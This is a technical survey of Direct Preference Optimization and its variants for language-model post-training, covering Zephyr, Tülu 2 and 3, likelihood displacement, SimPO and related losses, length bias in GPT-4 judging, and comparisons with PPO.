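The main tests were MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-turn conversations out of ten, and AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7 per cent. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding.

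The comparison with Llama 2 Chat mixes several differences, including the base model. A smaller experiment says more about DPO, because the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways and changed only the stages:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
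| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 |

DPO without SFT failed badly. The model never learned the chat format, and its replies ran on into strings of the markers that separate speakers. The last two rows share the same preferred answers. Training the model to imitate those answers lowered both scores, while training it to prefer them to the rejected answers raised the MT-Bench score. DPO's 0.42-point gain on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2, so only the MT-Bench result supports the claim that DPO helped.

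After one pass of DPO through the data, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly. This normally signals overfitting, yet two further passes still improved its chat scores. The best version had one pass of SFT and three of DPO. With more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

GPT-4 both rated the training answers and judged the finished model. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that it favours long answers, even wrong ones, and models trained on its own output. They also trained Zephyr only for helpfulness and left safety aside. Their addition to the original paper was mostly practical. They showed that DPO worked on a strong new base model with machine-made preferences and a few hours of computing. They also published their code, data and settings, which were reused in the next test of DPO.

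### Tülu 2 and the move to 70 billion weights

Both earlier papers had left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at Ai2 and the University of Washington answered this in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on about 326,000 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. Those settings had been chosen for a 7-billion-weight model, but, somewhat to the group's surprise, training was stable at all three sizes. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU processors, which a Google programme for researchers supplied.

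Each entry in the table gives the score before and after DPO.

| Size | AlpacaEval (% won) | MT-Bench | TydiQA | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 1,248 → 1,437 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1,034 → 1,414 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

The 70-billion-weight model had the best MT-Bench score of any open-weight model at the time. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and coding rose or fell only slightly. But scores on TydiQA, which asks questions about a given passage in a range of languages, fell enough to lower the biggest model's average over seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1, despite its gain on AlpacaEval.

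Ivison and colleagues attributed the TydiQA result to the training data, which were mostly in English. Length may be a second cause. TydiQA scores how closely a reply's wording matches a short reference answer, so a model that adds explanation loses points even when it is right. The TydiQA losses correlate with the growth in answer length, which was 15 per cent for the smallest model, 37 per cent for the middle one and 40 per cent for the largest. Three models are too few to separate the two explanations, but anyone could test them, because the group released its checkpoints. Longer answers may also have inflated the AlpacaEval gains, because GPT-4 is known to rate them more highly.

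Because the UltraFeedback preference data were public, the group also discovered that they contain prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It therefore left TruthfulQA out when it compared models trained on UltraFeedback. The Zephyr paper had reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.44, just ahead of the 56.28 of Mistral's own chat model, but the overlap makes that comparison unreliable.

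Tülu 2 showed that DPO stayed stable on models more than ten times the size of those in the original DPO paper. It did not compare DPO with PPO, but called for such a comparison at scale. All these models are now far behind current ones, and their scores matter only as a record of what DPO changed.

### When preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the worked example they were +2 and −1, a gap of 3. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 have the same gap, so they give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.554, even though the preferred answer would then be only about a third as probable as it was before training.

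DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO on held-out pairs and found that both probabilities had dropped sharply. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the probability a pair loses must go to answers outside the data, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes. Whether that does harm depends on which answers gain. A shift from a preferred "Yes" to a lower-case "yes", for example, is harmless.

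*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found cases where lowering the probability of the preferred answer during training does harm. The Princeton group called this effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with single-token answers to one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

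The mechanism lies in the network's last layer, where a list of numbers called the hidden vector represents the text so far and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector. One DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Similar tokens have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including the part of the meaning that matters.

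An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this to the hidden vector raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2. If the probabilities start at 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", they become about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.004. The loss improves because "No" goes from 17 times as probable as "Never" to 126 times, but more than a third of the probability of "No" has moved to "Yes".

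For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how strongly a pair will cause displacement. Let *H*_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and *H*_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

*H*_w · *H*_l − *H*_w · *H*_w

and a high value means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test it, the group ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the further the preferred answers fell, and on the lowest-scoring sets they became more probable. Counting how many characters two answers have in common, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

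The most worrying result was that DPO training meant only to make models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. The group took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request in a set, marked refusals as preferable, and trained the model on these pairs. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The smaller Gemma 2B fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and both models did similarly badly on held-out prompts. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another very like it, and the probability shifted to answers that complied.

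### Competing explanations and remedies

*From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by Rafailov and others, attributed the fall in preferred answers' probabilities to the SFT stage rather than to similarity. If the reference model has just been trained on the preferred answers, as in the original dialogue experiment, their probabilities are already about as high as training can make them, and DPO should be expected to lower them. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped that stage, the average for preferred answers showed little trend. But Razin and colleagues also saw these probabilities fall in base models with no SFT, so the stage may contribute to the fall without being necessary for it.

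*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a third account, which it calls the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a rejected answer that was already very improbable, the freed probability goes mostly to the single most probable answer, and nearly every other answer becomes less probable, including the preferred one. This would explain why DPO tends to work better with answers sampled from the model being trained, since the rejected ones are then less improbable. For datasets written by other models, the paper proposes a round of SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO. In its experiments, the other answers then lost probability more slowly.

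The refusal experiment shows that this remedy has limits. Razin and colleagues sampled both answers from the model itself, and displacement still halved Llama's refusal rate. Sampling from the model makes rejected answers more probable, which reduces squeezing, but it can also produce two near-identical answers, and their theory predicts displacement in that case. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary with the data.

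Some of the decline may be correct. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an idealised DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. If the implied chance is too high, the answer should lose probability, whether it was the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. This fits the good chat scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2. Razin and colleagues likewise took DPO's success on general benchmarks as a sign that displacement is often harmless there.

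Several proposed remedies change the loss or the optimiser. The most common adds an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) weakens the push that lowers the rejected answer's probability, much as GAW-PO does token by token. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the push on rejected answers makes errors grow fastest. It uses an optimiser that avoids such regions.

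Removing DPO's push against rejected answers altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO gradient and found that this push had no clear benefit on prompts like the training data, but helped shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts later in training. The push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

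The other approach is to change the data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Refusal rates then rose above their starting point by more than they had with an added SFT term. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs worked about as well, but the rates dropped again when more were kept. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, also found that a clear difference between the answers in each pair matters a great deal. DPO on answers from two models weaker than the student raised the student's score on school mathematics from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent, while SFT on the better of those answers lowered it to 70.3 per cent.

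Discarding 85 per cent or more of a dataset is a serious drawback, and the refusal result comes from two small models and one collection of prompts. But the similarity score takes only one pass of the model over the data, with no training, so a researcher can check for near-identical pairs before running DPO.

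## Comparing preference methods under controlled conditions

By the end of 2024, researchers had published about 20 variants of DPO. Each new paper tended to report better scores, but on a different model, dataset or set of tests from the last.

Open weights let different groups compare preference methods using the same checkpoint, preference pairs and benchmarks. The training settings can still favour one method, because a group may tune its own method more carefully than the others. The choice of checkpoint can also matter. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which the weaker of two SFT models performed far better than the other after both were trained with DPO.

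### Three variants and the problems behind them

For one preference pair, let *g* be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. DPO's loss is then −log σ(β*g*), which goes on falling however large *g* becomes. Training can therefore keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to prevent this, and to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences follow from a hidden score for each answer. The IPO loss is

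(*g* − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a setting that plays the part of β. With τ at 0.1, the target for *g* is 5. If *g* reaches 8, the IPO loss is 9 and the next step narrows the gap, whereas DPO with β at 0.1 would widen it further. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can meet its target and still leave a pair in the wrong order, because the target is relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. A *g* of exactly 5 brings the IPO loss to zero, but the trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

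Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) changes both the training data and the loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argued that preference pairs are scarce and expensive, while labels marking a single answer as good or bad are cheaper and more plentiful. KTO maximises λ_D σ(r̂ − z) for a good answer and λ_U σ(z − r̂) for a bad one, where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, β log [π/π_ref], and z is β times the current model's KL divergence from π_ref. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count. The reference point z comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. Because σ flattens at both ends, answers whose r̂ is already far from z have little effect on training.

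Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they trained KTO on DPO's preference pairs split into single answers. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer good examples. They still concluded that no loss function of this kind is best in every setting.

Odds ratio preference optimisation, which *ORPO* (2024) introduced, drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one loss:

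−log p(*y*_w | x) − λ log σ( log odds(*y*_w | x) − log odds(*y*_l | x) )

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. The second raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, the answer "It is Paris", with a total probability of 0.36 over three tokens, has a p of about 0.71 and odds of about 2.5.

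### SimPO

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference model because it uses memory and computing time and plays no part when the finished model writes an answer. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the preferred answer may still end up less probable than the rejected one. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

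Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses that average as the reward. With |*y*| for the number of tokens in an answer, its loss is

−log σ( (β/|*y*_w|) log π(*y*_w | x) − (β/|*y*_l|) log π(*y*_l | x) − γ )

Dividing by length matters because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a preferred answer of 300 tokens totals −300 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens totals −100. Training on the totals would have to raise the preferred answer's probability enormously to rank it above the rejected one, whereas both answers start with the same average of −1.

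The target margin γ is the lead in reward that the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the average log-probabilities are −0.8 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The rewards are −1.6 and −2.4, so the lead is 0.8. The loss is −log σ(−0.2), or about 0.80, compared with 0.37 if γ were zero. The factor that scales the training step rises from 0.31 to 0.55, so SimPO makes larger updates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a small amount. The loss keeps falling after the lead passes γ, so γ does not limit the lead as IPO's target does.

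Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods, starting each from the same four models. They followed the Zephyr recipe for two of the models and used finished assistants released by Mistral and Meta for the other two. Each assistant generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model selected the best and worst as a pair. The assistants were stronger than the other two models, but they made the test less transparent because their developers had not disclosed the earlier preference training.

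The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the model won, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Mistral 7B assistant | Llama 3 8B, own SFT | Llama 3 8B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
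| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO outscored DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while IPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO every time. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions, SimPO led DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points. The methods' MT-Bench scores barely differed.

Most of SimPO's performance depended on the division by length. Without it, the first Mistral model's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, well below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. With the division but no margin, it scored 16.8. The margin added only 1.2 points on the Mistral assistant.

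SimPO also cut running time by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent, compared with a version of DPO that did not precompute the reference model's log probabilities. A possible drawback is that SimPO's loss has no term to keep the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, but acknowledged that it could happen. They also tuned every rival method before comparing it, which makes the results more credible than usual for a paper that introduces its own method.

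### Long answers and AI judges

The original AlpacaEval did not adjust for answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much length affects scores by varying one instruction to GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50 per cent against itself by definition. The model scored 22.9 per cent when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible. Preference training that merely lengthens a model's answers can therefore look like an improvement.

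To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which predicts a model's chance of winning a comparison from three terms: the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the question. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three instructions ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

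The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open models trained on preferences, while an older version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. This suggests that some open models had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers, whether or not their developers intended it. The AlpacaEval scores of Zephyr and Tülu 2 predate the correction.

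Correcting for length changes some of the comparisons between methods. On the Mistral assistant, CPO, another variant without a reference model, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8 per cent to 24.9) but a lower one after the correction (23.8 to 26.8), and SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 9.9 points to 5.3. On the Llama 3 assistant, however, the correction increased SimPO's lead from 2.6 points to 4.4, so length does not explain SimPO's advantage in general.

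The regression corrects for length but not for the judge's other biases, which may include a preference for lists. Arena-Hard had no length adjustment when Meng and colleagues used it. CPO beat SimPO on it in one of the four comparisons, and CPO's answers were about 50 per cent longer on average.

### DPO against PPO

Programming problems with test cases need no judge, and they produced the widest gaps between DPO and PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Code Llama models on competitive programming problems. With PPO, the model received a reward when its program passed all the tests. They compared this with an iterative form of DPO, which used the tests to sort the model's own programs into preference pairs.

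With the 34-billion-weight model, PPO raised the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6 to 44.4 per cent, and the share of competition problems from 3.9 to 9.1 per cent. Iterative DPO lowered them to 34.2 and 3.7 per cent. On CodeContest, a harder set, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2 per cent. The model trained with ordinary DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs solved no problems and produced meaningless fragments. Likelihood displacement could explain that collapse, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem may be nearly identical, but the experiment did not test for it.

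Xu and colleagues attributed DPO's failures to a mismatch between the preference data and what the model would write itself. In their simplest example, a reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The data contain one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, even if the third answer now has probability 0.9. PPO's drift penalty rules that out. The example is somewhat unfair, because the original DPO proof requires the reference model to give every answer some probability. But in their small simulation, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was missing from the data.

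A safety experiment with Llama 2 7B supports the explanation better. DPO starting from a model trained on unrelated instructions gave safe answers only 55.4 per cent of the time. Starting instead from a model given SFT on the preference dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8 per cent, and removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it to 95.8 per cent. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9 per cent, about the same as PPO's 99.5. However, a separate scoring model rated PPO's answers considerably more helpful. The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest tied.

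PPO was also sensitive to its settings. With a small batch of 64 examples per step and no other adjustments, it lowered the 34-billion-weight model's score on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Rescaling the training signal, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model towards the trained one together raised the score to 44.4 per cent. Poor settings may explain some of PPO's weak results elsewhere, but the effort Xu and colleagues put into PPO may also have widened its lead.

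*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference. Both methods started from the 13-billion-weight SFT version of Tülu 2 and used the same pairs from each of five datasets. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. PPO did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5).

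The choice of data made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm. Starting from a model that averaged 56.8, DPO produced models that scored from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 sets of preference data. However, the range across 14 options will usually exceed the difference between two algorithms, and the lowest score came from a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, largely because it badly damaged safety. A comparison within one dataset, UltraFeedback, is more informative. It contains both an overall rating of each answer and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the pairs by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0, with the answers themselves unchanged. That gain is as large as PPO's average advantage and needs no extra training.

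A better reward model helped PPO less than Ivison and colleagues expected. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53 to 58 per cent, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. They still recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best results. For a group with few processors, starting with better preference pairs takes less compute.

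### Twenty variants and four model sizes

Most of these comparisons used models of 7 billion weights or more and ran each method once. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested how both model size and chance affect the results, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistants at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The study took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours, so a university group could repeat it.

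Li trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with DPO and each of 19 variants, using five random seeds per method. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent on GSM8K. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and only SimPO significantly worse, at 38.2 per cent. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO but still missed the strict threshold for significance, so five runs per method were too few to rule out useful gains.

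SimPO's poor score may come from its settings. Li lists a β of 0.1, with a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO used that β, the preferred answer's average log-probability would have to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to reach the target margin γ, making its typical token about 150 times as probable. At a β of 2, the required difference would be 0.25. Using the same settings for every method removes one source of unfairness, but it can introduce another when a symbol such as β multiplies different quantities in different methods.

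The ranking also changed with size:

| Method | GSM8K at 1.5 billion (%) | GSM8K at 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the evidence for this is thin. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion weights is 26 of the 1,319 test problems, and a software fault had removed the random variation between seeds. Li corrected the fault and repeated some runs at the two middle sizes, but the published 7-billion results have no real estimate of chance variation. Most of SimPO's advantage over SFT at 7 billion weights came from how the answers were formatted. The main score counts an answer only if it follows a fixed format. A more lenient reading lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which leaves them at about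 81 and 80 per cent.

The choice of method hardly mattered outside the trained task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the trained task, but by only 0.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by a similar amount on tests of general reasoning.

Reinforcement learning did best at 1.5 billion weights, where a form of GRPO scored 58.0 per cent, nearly 9 points above DPO. Li did not run it on the larger models. Together with the results on programming, this favours training on the model's own fresh answers when a program can check them. The case for replacing DPO with another loss on the same fixed pairs is weaker. SimPO has the best evidence of the four variants here, but its advantage depends on the model, the test and careful tuning. Researchers have also adopted length normalisation without SimPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a length-normalised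 form of DPO, on the advice of Ai2's Tülu 3 project, and keeps its settings fixed for each model while varying the preference data.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

The school-mathematics gain that Geng and Lambert reported from DPO on weak answers suggests that collecting better answers isn't always necessary, even though data matter so much. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more widely in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained two Llama assistants on what remained. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

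| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the preferred weak answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitation trained the models to reproduce preferred answers that were worse than their own. DPO used the same preferred answers but compared them with even worse ones, and both models improved slightly.

An artificial experiment with Llama 3.2 3B shows the mechanism more clearly. The model normally put 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. DPO on the original pairs had taught the model to add headings, and it used far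 more than any answer in the data. DPO could just as easily amplify an unwanted difference between preferred and rejected answers, such as length.

Geng and colleagues then checked whether this worked for general quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-weight model, so the preferred answers were on average exactly as good as what it could already write. Its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7. DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2, so the small gain did not come from DPO training as such.

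Geng and colleagues ran a practical test starting from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. Ai2 had built that model's preference data with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of ratings from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced every preferred answer with one from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected answer with one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. They used no ratings and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Generating the answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation, and the resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

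The preferred answers still had to be at least roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Above that level, the size of the difference within each pair influenced the result most.

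## What technical reports and published recipes add

Geng and colleagues could rebuild Tülu 3's preference data from weak answers because Ai2 had published the prompts and the SFT checkpoint. The final weights alone would not have been enough, because researchers can't recover the training data, the order of the stages, the settings or the failed attempts from them.

Even a minor training setting can change how well a model performs. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report that their models did worse when trained with one software framework than with others. They traced most of the gap to the way a widely used program averaged the loss, a cause nobody could have found by inspecting the finished weights. Suppose a batch holds one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens counts every token equally. Averaging each answer separately and then averaging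 the two results makes a token in the short answer count nine times as much as a token in the long one. The team fixed the problem by summing the losses instead.

Developers disclose very different amounts about post-training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback but withheld the data and the details of training, citing competition and safety. Meta gave a fuller account of Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to a summary by Lambert and colleagues, Meta trained the model over several rounds on outputs from earlier versions, with extensive human feedback, and used strong models to write extra instructions. Meta did not publish the data, however. In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

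DeepSeek's reports are also uneven in what they disclose. Blankvoort (2026) notes in *The benefits of open-source AI* that DeepSeek described its GRPO algorithm well enough for others to adopt it quickly, while its high-quality dataset stayed obscure. Any competent group can program an algorithm from a few formulas, but a dataset is of little use to others until its owner releases it.

| Model | Weights | Post-training method | Post-training data | Pretraining data |
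|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Closed | Named, without details | Withheld | Withheld |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Open | Described | Withheld | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Open | Described | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Open | Described, with code | Released | Withheld by Meta, which made the base model |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Open | Described, with code | Released | Released |

### The Tülu 3 recipe

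Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and later applied the same recipe to the version with 405 billion. The team chose skills to improve, such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, and picked tests for each. It used some of the tests to guide its decisions and didn't look at the scores on the rest until the models were finished.

The team began with about 23 million prompts, nearly all from public datasets. To fill gaps, it had GPT-4o write new problems from the point of view of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher, drawn from a list of about 250,000. It then searched the training data for test questions. A question counted as a match if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example. The team removed 11.3 per cent of one popular mathematics dataset as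 a result.

The supervised fine-tuning set has 939,344 prompts with answers. The team kept many existing answers written by people or strong models. GPT-4o wrote most of the new ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to the new Python problems. To choose the mix, the team first trained a separate model for each skill to estimate how high each score could go, then combined the datasets.

They also removed parts of the final mix one at a time. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1 per cent. Without the prompts built from invented people, its score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged.

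The random seed also had a noticeable effect. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. Many published differences between preference methods are smaller than that spread.

For Tülu 3's preference training, the team usually collected four answers to each prompt from different models. Some answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team then averaged each answer's four ratings and used the averages to form pairs, much as Zephyr's developers had. The final sets had 271,409 pairs for the model with 8 billion weights and 334,302 for the one with 70 billion.

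The loss was a length-normalised form of DPO:

−log σ( (β/|*y*_w|) log [π(*y*_w | x) / π_ref(*y*_w | x)] − (β/|*y*_l|) log [π(*y*_l | x) / π_ref(*y*_l | x)] )

Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, as SimPO does with log-probabilities, but keeps the reference model. The per-token averages are much smaller than the totals, so β has to be larger, and the team used 5.

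The trial behind this choice was less decisive than it looks, because the winning method, length-normalised DPO, had the most runs. All the methods started from an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 in its only run, and the better of two runs scored 55.5 for PPO and 52.9 for SimPO. Length-normalised DPO had six runs, which scored from 46.8 to 57.3, so the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

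The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the team introduced, and it used PPO. The 29,946 prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions that a program could check. The reward was 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

The table shows the 8-billion-weight model after each stage, next to Meta's own assistant built on the same base model.

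| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
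| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

DPO used 80 GPU-hours and produced most of the gain after SFT. The final RLVR run used 520 GPU-hours and added 0.4 points to the average, mostly through the three skills it trained. RLVR left the average unchanged for the model with 70 billion weights. But for the model with 405 billion, 75 steps on MATH problems alone raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, and the score was still rising when the team ran out of computing time. DPO and RLVR both made the smaller model less safe on the team's own tests.

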